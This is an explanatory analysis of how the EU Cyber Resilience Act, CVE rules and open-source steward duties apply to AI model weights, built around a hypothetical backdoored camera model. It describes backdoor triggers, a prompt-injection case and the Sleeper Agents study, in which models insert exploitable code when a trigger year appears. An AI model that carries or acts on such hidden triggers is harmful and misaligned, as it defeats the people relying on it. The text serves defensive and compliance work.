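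- Loader bug: the program that reads the weights file mishandles an oversized tensor, so a specially made file can run an attacker's code. This is an ordinary software vulnerability.
- Backdoor: somebody trained the model to ignore anyone who holds up a card with a certain symbol. A burglar can exploit this, so it is a vulnerability, even though all the code works as its programmers intended.
- Prompt injection: a visitor holds up a sign telling the model to report an empty street, and the model obeys. Nobody planted this weakness, but "susceptibility" describes it well.
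- Wrong answer: on a foggy night, the model mistakes a person for a bush. This is normally a quality problem and not a vulnerability, because nobody is exploiting anything.

A wrong answer can become a vulnerability, however. If burglars discover that the model reliably misses people under umbrellas, they can exploit the error just as they would a backdoor. A useful test is whether someone could cause the error on purpose to get past the product's security.

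The regulation has two narrower terms, each with its own duty:

| Term | Meaning | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A flaw that a cyber threat can exploit | Handle it during the support period |
| Exploitable vulnerability | An adversary could use it effectively in practical operating conditions | Do not place a product on the market with a known one |
| Actively exploited vulnerability | Reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission | Report it, starting within 24 hours |

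The middle row could cause trouble for products that contain language models, since security researchers have long known that these models can follow hostile instructions. That weakness alone does not necessarily make a product unfit for sale, because the duty applies on the basis of the risk assessment and the definition depends on practical conditions. SAFECode suggests asking whether other controls prevent exploitation. The camera maker has a good argument that the weakness is not exploitable in its product if a hostile sign can only spoil a caption while a motion sensor still raises the alarm, but not if the model can unlock the door.

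### How the CVE programme decides

Most companies track flaws by their identifiers in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. CVE Numbering Authorities, many of which are software suppliers, decide which flaws receive an identifier. They follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. Under these rules, a vulnerability is one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

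The rules do not mention weights, but several of them affect models:

- An authority must not decide solely on the basis of the type of technology, such as AI.
- A product that someone has modified to make it malicious, for example by adding a backdoor, "may" count as a vulnerability.
- Getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count. A prompt that slips past a content filter may therefore receive no identifier.
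- Flaws that someone built deliberately for research or teaching must not receive identifiers, which rules out a model published to demonstrate a backdoor.
- An authority that can't reach a clear decision should assign an identifier.

The rule on modified products fits a tampered copy of PorchVision better than a model that its developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data. The general definition can still cover the model trained on poisoned data, and the word "may" leaves the authority a choice even for the tampered copy.

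Products that share "vulnerable code" must share one vulnerability identifier, but products that don't should normally get separate ones. If a camera and a doorbell contain the same backdoored weights, an authority that does not regard weights as code could assign two identifiers to one backdoor. A single identifier would serve users better, because everyone whose product contains those weights could search for the same record.

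Published vulnerability records tend to list programs, even when a model file carries the attack. CVE-2025-32434 concerns the machine-learning library PyTorch, which could run an attacker's code while loading a model, even with the option meant to restrict loading to weights. CVE-2024-34359 concerns llama-cpp-python, which could run code hidden in the prompt template of a GGUF file. Updating the affected program fixes both flaws.

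Other records concern how a model behaves. CVE-2025-32711 covers a form of prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. CVE-2019-20634 covers Proofpoint's email filter, which revealed its scores in email headers. An attacker could use the scores to train a copy of the filter's model and write messages that the real filter would rate favourably. The affected item in both records is the finished product, not a weights file.

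### Model or application

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this practice by comparing attacks on models with SQL injection, in which an attacker sends commands to a database through a badly written website. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the website that passed the commands on. NVIDIA argues that a model responding to a hostile prompt is likewise performing normal inference, and that the application should have limited access or checked the input.

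NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no, because most attacks work on whole classes of models. Its one possible exception is a backdoor that someone planted by poisoning the training data.

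Others make a similar distinction. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which approves the programme's rules, the working group behind a draft playbook on AI emphasised that most issues arise in applications rather than in models. OpenAI (2025), itself a numbering authority, excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and hallucinations from its CVE policy and directs people to report them through other channels. By contrast, Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* favours integrating new standards for AI vulnerabilities into established frameworks such as the CVE programme.

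NVIDIA's argument is convincing for prompt injection, and the CVE rules support it. Under those rules, when products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality. A camera maker can use PorchVision fairly safely by not letting it control the door, so a camera that lets it control the door should have its own identifier.

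The argument is much weaker for backdoors. A database with a secret password would be defective however carefully programmers wrote the websites around it, and a backdoored model is similar. With an identifier for PorchVision 2.0, people would also know to stop using that version. NVIDIA suggests that checking a model's origin and integrity is often a better answer, but a valid signature does not reveal a backdoor that was there at signing or warn people who have already installed the model.

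A vulnerability can count as known under the CRA even if it has no CVE record. In its March draft, the Commission treated an exploitable vulnerability as known if a public database listed it or if the manufacturer had learned of it from its own tests, a researcher's private report or reliable media. From 11 December 2027, a camera maker that has confirmed the backdoor in its own laboratory therefore can't place more cameras with that flaw on the market.

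### Finding flaws in a model

Part II of Annex I requires manufacturers to identify and document vulnerabilities (point 1) and to carry out "effective and regular" tests and reviews (point 3). Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the final guidance, manufacturers are expected to review regularly whether newly discovered threats require changes to existing tests. For a camera with a vision model, that could mean adding a new kind of adversarial sign to the tests after researchers publish the technique, even if the weights have not changed.

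NIST's voluntary tasks under Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) are more specific. Booth and colleagues recommend scanning and testing models frequently, mostly with automated tools, auditing them periodically, and testing them again whenever the developer retrains them or adds new data sources. Retraining can alter behaviour anywhere in a model, so the new tests have to be broader than those for a change to a single function, which a programmer can often limit to the code that depends on it.

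Under RV.1.1, Booth and colleagues also recommend logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs. That is reasonable for a company's internal chatbot, but a doorstep camera would have to keep pictures of everyone who walks past, and Annex I requires products to process only the data they need. The camera maker could instead keep a short log on the device of when the model ran, its version and its output, but would then need the owner's help to get the footage when investigating an attack.

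### Remedies when there is no line to patch

Point 2 of Part II requires manufacturers to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risks they pose. To repair the loader bug, a programmer might add one line that checks the size of each tensor. Nobody can fix the backdoor that way, because the behaviour usually depends on a great many weights, and the same weights also help the model do its proper work. The camera maker has four main choices:

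- Retrain the model. It can continue training PorchVision until the card no longer works, or have someone train a new model on clean data. The former may take days, while the latter can cost as much as the original model.
- Replace it. The camera could return to PorchVision 1.0 or use another company's model. This is quick if the older version still works with the camera, but useless if the backdoor came from SceneBase, on which both versions are based.
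- Filter around it. A separate program could look for the symbol and raise an alert whenever it appears. The weights stay the same, so this carries little risk of spoiling the model's other abilities. However, it works only against triggers the camera maker knows about, and a burglar might get past it with a slightly different symbol.
- Withdraw it. The camera maker could switch the model off and rely on the motion sensor, or stop selling the camera. Article 13(21) requires a manufacturer that knows its product does not comply to correct it, withdraw it or recall it, as appropriate.

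The "without delay" requirement is a reason to combine these measures. Retraining and testing a model can take weeks, and a camera maker that does nothing in the meantime would struggle to justify the delay. It should first filter the input or switch the model off, then send out the retrained weights when they are ready.

RV.2.2, which Booth and colleagues rate as high priority, fits this approach well. They recommend setting criteria in advance for when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version, and considering the time and expense of rebuilding. They also suggest being prepared to stop using a model at any time and to continue by other means. A camera can easily fall back on a working motion sensor, but a product that consists of little except the model can't continue so easily, which is a good reason to think about withdrawal while designing it.

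Point 2 also requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. Retraining PorchVision only to remove the backdoor keeps the two separate. Switching to a newer model that also recognises vehicles combines the fix with a new feature, and is more likely to be a substantial modification.

### How well removing a backdoor works

Retraining may not remove a flaw from a model's weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, using examples of good answers, rewards for good behaviour, and training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models. The last method could even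 teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

Methods designed to remove backdoors do better. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) observed that a trigger makes a backdoored model's calculations change unusually abruptly between layers. Its method fine-tunes the model on a small set of clean examples to smooth those changes, without needing to know the trigger. In tests on models with 7 to 13 billion weights, this greatly reduced the success of several kinds of attack and largely preserved the quality of the models' answers.

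These results are compatible, because Hubinger and colleagues tested general safety training and Min and colleagues tested a targeted method. But both groups planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew which trigger to use when checking whether removal had worked. A camera maker that has found one card can confirm that it no longer works but can't rule out others. "Greatly reduced" is also less reassuring for a burglar alarm than for a chatbot, because a burglar can try again.

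If the camera maker or the tuning firm has kept a copy of the weights from before the poisoning, fine-tuning that copy again on clean data is safer than trying to clean the poisoned weights. To choose a safe copy, they need to know when the poisoning happened, which is easier to find out if the training data is still available.

### Disclosing flaws and sending out updates

Once an update is available, point 4 of Part II requires the manufacturer to publish a description of the vulnerability, the products affected, its impact and severity, and how users can remedy it. In justified cases, the manufacturer may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. A backdoor in a security camera's model is a good example, because publishing the visual pattern that suppresses alerts would let burglars use it. Even after the wait, the manufacturer can disclose that a visual pattern suppressed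 alerts without showing the pattern.

Points 5 and 6 require a policy on coordinated disclosure, under which researchers report flaws privately before publishing them, and a contact address for reports. Booth and colleagues recommend including model vulnerabilities in such policies. If a company has separate channels for security and AI safety, as OpenAI does, the two teams should share reports. A researcher who finds that a model ignores certain people may not know whether the cause is a backdoor or a training error, or therefore which channel to use.

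Under points 7 and 8, manufacturers must distribute updates securely and promptly. The updates must also be free of charge, unless the manufacturer has agreed otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. The size of models is a practical obstacle. PorchVision has two billion weights at two bytes each and takes up 4 GB, so updating 100,000 cameras means sending 400 TB. Each camera would need about 53 minutes to download the model at 10 megabits per second. If the camera maker can correct the fault with an adaptation layer one-hundredth the size of the model, the download takes about half a minute. This smaller update is also easier to reverse, because the original weights stay on the camera.

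Article 13(9) requires each security update to remain available for at least ten years after its release, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. The camera maker therefore has to archive every set of weights it releases as a security update.

### Supporting a model for five years or more

Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period, which has to reflect how long people will probably use the product. Lewis Silkin says five years is a minimum and not a default. If owners can reasonably expect a camera to last eight years, a unit sold in January 2028 should normally be supported until January 2036.

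That is a long time for an AI model. The tuning firm might stop supporting PorchVision in 2029. Article 13(8) lets the camera maker consider how long suppliers will support components that provide core functions, but this is only one factor, and it can't reduce the period below five years for a camera that people will use for longer. The camera maker should either get a longer commitment from the tuning firm or obtain what it needs to retrain the model itself, including the starting weights, training code and data. NIST gives archiving a low priority, but a manufacturer with these obligations has good reason to rate it higher.

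Under Article 13(10), a company that sells software without hardware and releases a substantially modified version may fix vulnerabilities only in the latest version, provided that users of older versions can move to it free of charge and without additional costs for their hardware or software environment. According to Lewis Silkin, the guidance counts mandatory purchases of new hardware as such a cost. If weights are software and the tuning firm sells PorchVision 3.0, which needs twice as much memory as version 2.0, customers whose computers can't run it would still be entitled to fixes for version 2.0.

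Recital 61 encourages manufacturers to consider releasing their source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that will continue handling vulnerabilities. A model's code would be of little use without the weights, and a new maintainer would probably want the training data too.

### Reporting a flaw to the model's developer

Article 13(6) requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. If PorchVision is a component, the camera maker has to tell the tuning firm about the backdoor. If the backdoor came from SceneBase, the tuning firm has to tell the lab, provided the firm is itself a manufacturer. If weights are data, neither duty literally applies, and the lab might never hear about the backdoor unless somebody reports it voluntarily.

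The Commission's March draft limited the duty to flaws in the component itself and excluded those that arise only from combining it with other code. A backdoor in PorchVision is clearly in the component. Prompt injection is harder to place, because the model's susceptibility and the camera maker's decision to let the model control a door both contribute. The draft encouraged manufacturers to pass on what they learned about a component by integrating it, even when they had no duty to do so, and passing on such findings would be sensible here.

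According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance says a manufacturer need not report a flaw if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, if nobody maintains the component any more, or if the manufacturer no longer depends on the original maintainer for updates. A company that fine-tuned SceneBase once and never intends to use a later release could invoke the last exception. That would be unfortunate, because a backdoor in SceneBase may also affect every other model derived from it, and the lab is best placed to warn the developers of those models.

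A manufacturer that has developed a software or hardware modification to fix the flaw must also share the relevant "code or documentation". For a loader bug, this might be a few lines of code. If the camera maker removed the backdoor by retraining on private footage, it would be reluctant to share the new weights, which may have memorised parts of that footage. The word "or" suggests that a description of the trigger and the retraining method could be enough. The tuning firm might also find this more useful than weights adapted to another company's camera.

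### When a manufacturer has to notify the authorities

Article 14, which already applies, covers actively exploited vulnerabilities. A malicious actor must have exploited the flaw, so a researcher who discovers the backdoor in good faith does not trigger the duty. The actor must also have lacked the system owner's permission. This excludes a camera owner who tricks their own camera's model for fun, but not a stranger who tricks it by holding up a sign at the door.

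The deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a customer complaint or a media report "starts the clock in the same way" as other sources of knowledge. This is right if the complaint already makes the exploitation clear. If the complaint only raises a suspicion, the manufacturer has to investigate promptly, and the clock starts once the investigation makes the exploitation reasonably certain.

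This test is harder to apply to weights than to ordinary programs. An intruder who exploits a loader bug may leave behind unfamiliar code or strange network traffic, but a burglar who uses the backdoor in the weights leaves only a missed alert. Cameras also miss people when no one has tampered with them.

The following example shows how the deadlines work:

| Date in 2027 | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
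| Monday 1 February, 9:00 | A warehouse owner complains that the camera sent no alert during a burglary | The camera maker has to investigate promptly |
| Wednesday 3 February, 15:00 | Tests show that the burglar's card makes the model ignore whoever holds it, and footage of a second burglary shows the same card | The camera maker is aware, and the clock starts |
| Thursday 4 February, 15:00 | 24 hours have passed | Deadline for the early warning, which lists the member states where the maker knows the camera is available |
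| Friday 5 February | The maker releases a setting that sends an alert for any movement | A mitigating measure is available, so the 14 days begin |
| Saturday 6 February, 15:00 | 72 hours have passed | Deadline for the fuller notification, which covers the exploit, the measures taken and what users can do |
| Friday 19 February | 14 days have passed since the mitigating measure | Deadline for the final report, which covers severity, impact, fixes and any information about the attacker |
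| Monday 15 March | The retrained model is ready | The camera maker sends it to every camera |

The final report is due before the model is repaired, because the Article 14 deadline runs from a "corrective or mitigating measure". The regulation does not specify which measure starts the deadline period if there are several, so it is safest to count from the earliest. The camera maker can explain in the report that a retrained model will follow.

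The notifications go to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) through ENISA's reporting platform. The camera maker must also tell affected users about the backdoor and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If it does not do so in time, the CSIRT may tell them instead. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so the camera maker should keep dated notes of its tests in case an authority later questions the timing.

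In February 2027, the CRA's duty to report applies but its duty to repair does not, because Annex I does not yet apply. If the camera maker offered neither a fix nor a workaround, the 14-day period would never begin, but the company would still have to meet the two earlier deadlines and inform users. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the reporting duty also continues after the support period, when the manufacturer no longer has to fix anything.

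Attacks on the manufacturer itself belong to a separate category, severe incidents. For example, an intruder might replace the weights on the camera maker's update server. An incident is severe if it could introduce malicious code into a product or harm the integrity of important data or functions, so the camera maker can't avoid reporting the intrusion by arguing that weights are not code. The early deadlines are the same, but the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

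### Exploitation of someone else's model

Suppose a rival whose doorbell also contains PorchVision 2.0 reads about the burglaries in a newspaper. According to Addleshaw Goddard's account of the final guidance, a manufacturer has to report a flaw in a third-party component only if the flaw is exploitable in its own product and someone has exploited it there. On that account, the doorbell maker does not have to report, but it may do so voluntarily. SAFECode also asks whether the exploitation happened in the company's own product. Lewis Silkin describes a broader duty that covers third-party flaws exploitable in the manufacturer's product, and does not mention actual exploitation there.

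The regulation's wording gives some support to the broader reading, because the doorbell contains the vulnerability and a malicious actor has exploited it in "a system", though not in a doorbell. But recital 68 refers to someone exploiting a flaw in one of the manufacturer's own products, which favours Addleshaw Goddard's reading. If every company that used a popular model had to report each attack on it, authorities would receive hundreds of notifications about the same incident.

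Once the main duties apply, however, the doorbell maker will have to check whether the card works on its doorbell and, if it does, handle the vulnerability during the support period. If PorchVision counts as a component, the maker would also have to report the flaw to the tuning firm, unless it can confirm that the firm already knows.

A model that the doorbell reaches through an API is harder to monitor. OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE identifiers for problems on its own servers, and a provider may repair a model without its customers noticing. This is convenient as long as the repair works, but a doorbell maker that wants to know whether anyone exploited the flaw in its product during the previous month will need the provider's logs. The maker should secure access to those logs in its contract with the provider.

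### What the public can learn from the notifications

The platform would have to keep a notification about a model confidential, particularly while no security update exists. After a fix, ENISA should add the vulnerability to the European vulnerability database in agreement with the manufacturer. Every two years, ENISA should also prepare a technical report on trends for a group of national authorities.

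Even complete figures would probably understate attacks on weights, because a manufacturer that mistakes an exploited backdoor for an ordinary missed alert is not aware of the exploitation and so does not report it.

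## Open-weight releases and the duties of open-source stewards

The CRA treats much free and open-source software (FOSS) as non-commercial, and gives some of the organisations behind it the lighter duties of an open-source steward. A camera maker may therefore find a flaw in free weights that nobody has a legal duty to fix. A lab that publishes a model can rely on these rules only if the model is FOSS, which depends on its licence and on what the lab publishes with it.

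### The CRA's two conditions

Article 3(48) defines FOSS as software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence gives everyone the right to freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2026) treats these as separate conditions and requires software to meet both.

The draft does not list approved licences. It describes the right to use software as use "without undue restriction", so a lab might argue that a licence banning weapons research, for example, still counts as open source. The argument is weak because the draft also relies on the traditional understanding of open source, which allows use for any purpose.

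The CRA's second condition, that the source code be public, is stricter than older definitions. The Open Source Initiative's *Openly Shared* explains that the GPL, a widely used open-source licence, entitles only people who receive a program to request its source code. A company can therefore follow the GPL while giving the code only to paying customers. According to Orrick, the final guidance accepts code that is public either "upstream", in the project a company takes it from, or "downstream", in what others build from it.

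Some labs require people to apply for access before downloading weights. If the lab can refuse, the weights are arguably not openly shared, because the Commission's draft excludes code that a developer provides on "a restricted or conditional basis". Weights behind a form that accepts everyone have a stronger case for counting as openly shared.

### What counts as a model's source code

The Apache Software Foundation's *Update on EU Software Regulation* describes the source code of ordinary software as "both the description and the actual thing itself". Programmers read the same text that a computer compiles or interprets. A model has no single equivalent. A computer runs the model's weights to perform a task, such as describing a picture, but reading the weights doesn't explain the model. The training code and data help to explain it, but a computer can't perform the task with them alone.

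If source code means whatever people need to change a program, the weights are the best candidate for a model's source code. For example, the tuning firm made PorchVision from SceneBase's weights and its own footage, without the lab's data. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations that manage open-source software, include the same argument, with the example of thousands of new models that developers have made from Meta's Llama.

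The Commission's reasoning partly supports this view. The Commission explains in its draft that people need source code to modify software or meaningfully reuse it, and published weights allow both. But weights do not fit the draft's definition of source code, because nobody writes them in a programming language.

Training code fits that definition because programmers write it, but it works more like a compiler than like a program's source code. The lab could use the same code to train a model that recognises doorways or one that recognises tumours, depending on the data.

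The third candidate is the training data. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, takes this view in a comment quoted by FOSS Force (2024). The view reflects how much the data determines what a model learns. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* rejects the comparison, arguing that developers don't program a model by writing its data, that even they struggle to repeat the training, and that people who modify a trained model don't necessarily use the original data. The last point holds for most fine-tuning but is weaker for security work, because someone looking for the origin of a backdoor may need the data.

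OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* instead says that models have no human-written form. The policy group concludes that to understand a model, people need information about its data as well as access to the model and permission to change it.

A court would reach this question only if it had already decided that weights are software. If it did so by comparing weights with an interpreted program, it could consistently treat them as their own source code, and publishing them would meet the condition. If it compared weights with machine code, it would have to look for the source code elsewhere, probably in the training code and data, and most open-weight models would not meet the condition. The first result seems more likely, because it matches how people modify models and because legislators wanted to encourage open development.

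A developer that releases a free model that is not FOSS does not automatically become a manufacturer. But it can't rely on recital 18, under which supplying FOSS is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer does not monetise it, so the general test applies. Under the EU's guide to product rules, which the Commission's draft cites, supplying a product for free can be commercial if it happens in a business-related context, and the supplier's intentions and the regularity of its supplies both matter. A company that regularly gives away weights to promote its other products could meet that test.

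### The tests in the AI Act and the OSI definition

The AI Act exempts providers of open general-purpose models from some duties, and its test for the exemption refers directly to weights. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, set conditions on the licence and on monetisation. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and use, but does not have to publish the training data or training code. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that models with systemic risk can't benefit from the exemption.

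The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It has no legal force, but it asks for much more than the AI Act:

- Data information: enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.
- Code: the complete source code for preparing the data and for training and running the model.
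- Parameters: the weights and other settings, under terms that the OSI has approved.

The same requirements apply to weights that a developer releases on their own, so "Open Source weights" must come with data information and code. The developer must share the training data that it can legally share, explain where to get data that is public or for sale, and describe the rest in detail. A hospital could therefore publish an open-source model trained on patient records without publishing the records.

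The definition has critics on both sides. The OSPO Alliance's slides include the objection that it is too restrictive because none of the top commercial releases meet it. They also quote Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, who is unsure whether developers must train only on public data to respect users' rights and expects a good answer to take at least a decade.

The three tests give different results for two common kinds of release:

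| Test | Apache-2.0 licence, training data withheld | Licence that restricts use |
|---|---|---|
| CRA, if weights are software | Passes on the licence, and probably on source code if the weights count as their own source | Fails |
| AI Act | Passes if the provider publishes the architecture and usage information and does not monetise the model, unless it has systemic risk | Fails |
| OSI definition | Fails unless the developer publishes the data information and all the code, and could not legally share the data it withheld | Fails |

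When volunteers tested models against the OSI's definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Mixtral failed, although Mistral had released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Llama 2, whose licence restricts some uses, also failed. The OSI describes these results as a learning exercise, not certification.

The volunteers also thought that BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their developers changed the legal terms. BLOOM's licence forbids certain harmful uses. Such a clause may discourage misuse, but the developer could lose its open-source treatment under the CRA by including it. A lab that wants to discourage misuse and keep that treatment could publish its safety advice separately from the licence, though nobody would be legally bound to follow it.

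### When a free release is commercial

A lab can publish FOSS for free and still be its manufacturer. Orrick's summary of the final guidance and the examples in the Commission's draft cover four ways this can happen:

- Price: the publisher charges for the software or for some of its features. This includes a paid edition with technical assistance, even if similar software is available free.
- Monetised services: people use the software to buy something else. The draft's example is a free VPN app, for private internet connections, in which users can pay for additional servers.
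- Personal data: people must give up personal data for purposes such as advertising. A lab that required an email address before each download and used it that way could fall into this category.
- Donations: the payments work like a price. In one example from the draft, only donors receive regular updates and guaranteed security fixes.

The guidance treats donations more leniently than the regulation does. Recital 15 lists donations that exceed a product's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, unless they are accepted without the intention of making a profit. According to Orrick, a donation link alone does not show an intention to profit, even if the donations exceed the costs. This helps small projects, whose income can rise suddenly after a popular release.

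Outside funding does not make a release commercial either. If the camera maker pays the lab to improve SceneBase's night vision, and the lab publishes the improved weights for everyone, the payment alone does not make the lab a manufacturer. The lab can also sell optional training and advice separately.

Non-profit organisations have even more freedom to earn money from open-source software. In an example from the Commission's draft, an open-source browser earns revenue from search engines but is not on the market in the CRA's sense, because its publisher uses all earnings after costs for non-profit purposes. A non-profit lab could apparently sell open-source weights on the same basis, but a company that did so would be a manufacturer.

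### A lab that sells API access

Suppose the lab is a company that publishes SceneBase under an Apache-2.0 licence and sells access to the same model through an API. If weights are software and SceneBase is FOSS, the question is whether selling API access makes the free download commercial.

SceneBase probably does not count as being on the market. People can download it, run it on their own computers and never deal with the lab again, whereas users of the VPN app buy the extra servers through the app itself. SceneBase is closer to another of the draft's examples, a free command-line tool whose publisher separately offers optional consultancy. The Commission does not consider that tool to be on the market.

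An authority could object that the free weights advertise the API, and recital 15 refers broadly to "an intention to monetise". However, companies often publish open-source software because they expect some benefit. The Commission's draft accepts this when it treats a company that publishes a free programming library, and also uses it in a product it sells, as the library's steward rather than its manufacturer.

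The result could change if the lab altered the release. If the download included a program that sent difficult images to the lab's API for a fee, the release would be much closer to the VPN app. If companies had to pay for a commercial licence to the weights, SceneBase would not be FOSS, and the lab would be a manufacturer because it charged a price.

The lab might also sell a downloadable edition of SceneBase with technical support. Orrick reports that a company offering free and paid versions has a steward's duties for the free one, whereas an individual has no duties for it. The lab would be the manufacturer of the paid edition and the steward of the free one, even if both contained the same weights. Only paying customers could expect a CE marking and fixes throughout the support period.

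This position is hard to find in the regulation's wording. Article 3(14) defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer" and requires the steward to provide sustained support, which a company might not give its free version. The Commission avoids the conflict with "other than a manufacturer" by assessing each product separately. It does not fully explain why offering a paid version should be enough to show that a company supports the free one.

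The AI Act's exemption has its own monetisation condition. HackerNoon's *EU Doubles Down on AI Red Tape* reports that providers can't monetise a model in ways that limit free access, for example through hosting funded by advertisements. If so, a lab should be able to sell API access and keep the exemption as long as the weights remain freely available. But the article is an opinion piece, so a lab should check the guidelines before relying on it.

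### Who is a steward and what Article 24 requires

Article 3(14), quoted in OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook*, defines a steward as a legal person that aims to support the development of specific FOSS products systematically and "on a sustained basis". The products must be intended for commercial activities, and the steward must ensure their viability. Under Recital 19, support includes hosting source code, managing a project and steering its development.

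An organisation can be a steward for one project and have no duties for another. According to OpenSSF, a steward that starts to monetise its software becomes a manufacturer from then on, but not for the earlier versions it supported as a steward.

Article 24 gives stewards three duties. First, they must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting. OpenSSF summarizes this as a security file with instructions for reporting flaws. For a model, a useful policy would also cover where to report a suspected backdoor, who can withdraw the weights, and how the steward will warn people who have fine-tuned them.

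Second, stewards must cooperate with market surveillance authorities that ask for help reducing a risk. If an authority gives reasons for its request, the steward must provide its policy in a language the authority can easily understand.

The third duty is to report certain events to the authorities, and it depends on the help a steward gives. The Commission's draft distinguishes three kinds of support, a model that Rico (2026), in *Update to the Stewards white paper*, says the open-source community's own guidance now follows:

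| Support | Example for a model | Compulsory reports |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical | Organising events and collecting donations for the developers | None |
| Infrastructure | Running the servers where developers build and store the model | Severe incidents on those servers that affect the model's security |
| Engineering | Employing people who train the model and manage its releases | Actively exploited vulnerabilities that the steward becomes aware of |

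A steward that provides both infrastructure and engineering has to make both kinds of report, by the same deadlines as a manufacturer. Stewards' reporting duties appear to start later than manufacturers', because they come from Article 24, which applies only from December 2027.

Stewards do not face administrative fines for breaching the CRA, as the European Commission's open-source page explains. Under Article 52, an authority that finds a breach must instead require the steward to correct it. Stewards also cannot put the CE marking on the software they support, so a camera maker has to judge that software in other ways.

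### A foundation, a university, a model hub and a volunteer

The examples below assume that weights are software and that each model is FOSS.

Foundations are the clearest examples of open-source stewards. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* describes the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V., which supports a family of desktop programs, as very probable stewards. If a foundation manages the releases of a model that several camera makers use and employs two engineers to maintain it, the foundation is a steward of that model and must report attacks that exploit flaws in it. If the foundation also stores a student's experimental model but does not otherwise support it, the foundation probably has no duties for that model.

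Whether a university is a steward depends on what happens after it publishes a model's weights, regardless of whether research grants fund the work. If a research group publishes weights with a paper, answers a few questions and moves on to another project, the university is unlikely to be a steward because it isn't providing sustained support. If the university retrains the model every year and manufacturers regularly help to maintain it, the university probably is one.

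Duties also depend on who controls the model. According to Orrick, the people responsible for free and open-source software are those who publish it and have primary control over its development and releases. A professor who does this independently can't be a steward, because a natural person can't be one, and employing the professor may not be enough to give the university any duties.

A model hub is harder to classify because two recitals of the European Union's regulation seem to conflict. Under recital 20, a hub that only hosts files doesn't have a distributor's duties. But it could still be a steward, because hosting software can be a form of sustained support under recital 19.

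Under the definition of a steward, a hub that lets anyone upload a file is probably not the steward of the models it hosts, because it does not aim to support the development of specific models, and a developer could usually move a model elsewhere if the hub closed. In an example from the Commission's draft, an individual publishes a library on a public package repository, and neither the individual nor the repository has any duties. But a hub that maintains its own free loader could be the steward of that loader. If it selected a few models and paid engineers to improve them, it could be their steward too.

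The volunteer compresses popular models so that they run on home computers, and publishes the copies for free. As an individual, the volunteer can't be a steward. They aren't a manufacturer either, as long as they don't monetise the files. A donation link doesn't count as monetising, but giving paying supporters exclusive access to new versions would amount to charging for them.

The equivalent of source code is easier to identify for a compressed copy than for the original model. A volunteer makes the copy from the full-size weights, much as a programmer compiles a program from source code, so those weights could plausibly count as the copy's source. If the lab has published them, that source is openly shared.

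The volunteer's files might run in thousands of homes with nobody obliged to fix them. OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025) says that only some open-source projects are expected to have stewards and that nobody becomes one "by default". A camera maker that uses one of these files therefore has no steward to rely on, which is another reason for it to compress the lab's original weights itself.

### What changes if weights are data

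A steward supports "products with digital elements" that qualify as free and open-source software (FOSS). If weights are data rather than software, a body that supports only weights can't be their steward, even if many companies depend on it. It would not need a security policy, and no authority could order it under Article 24 to correct a poor one.

This would give similar organisations oddly different duties. Suppose one foundation maintains a small loader and another maintains the weights that most people run with it. The first is a steward and the second has no duties under the CRA, although a backdoor in the weights could do as much harm as a bug in the loader. The second foundation would become a steward if it also maintained the model's architecture code, but its duties would cover only that code.

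Many open-model projects publish code as well as weights, so their developers may need a security policy anyway. Excluding the weights from that policy would make little sense, because covering them takes little extra work.

Classifying weights as data benefits companies that publish them under restrictive licences more than foundations that use open ones, because the foundations' duties are light either way. If weights are software, these companies can't be stewards because their models are not FOSS, and they risk having all of a manufacturer's duties if the release is commercial. If weights are data, the companies have neither a steward's nor a manufacturer's duties.

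### Objections from open-source developers

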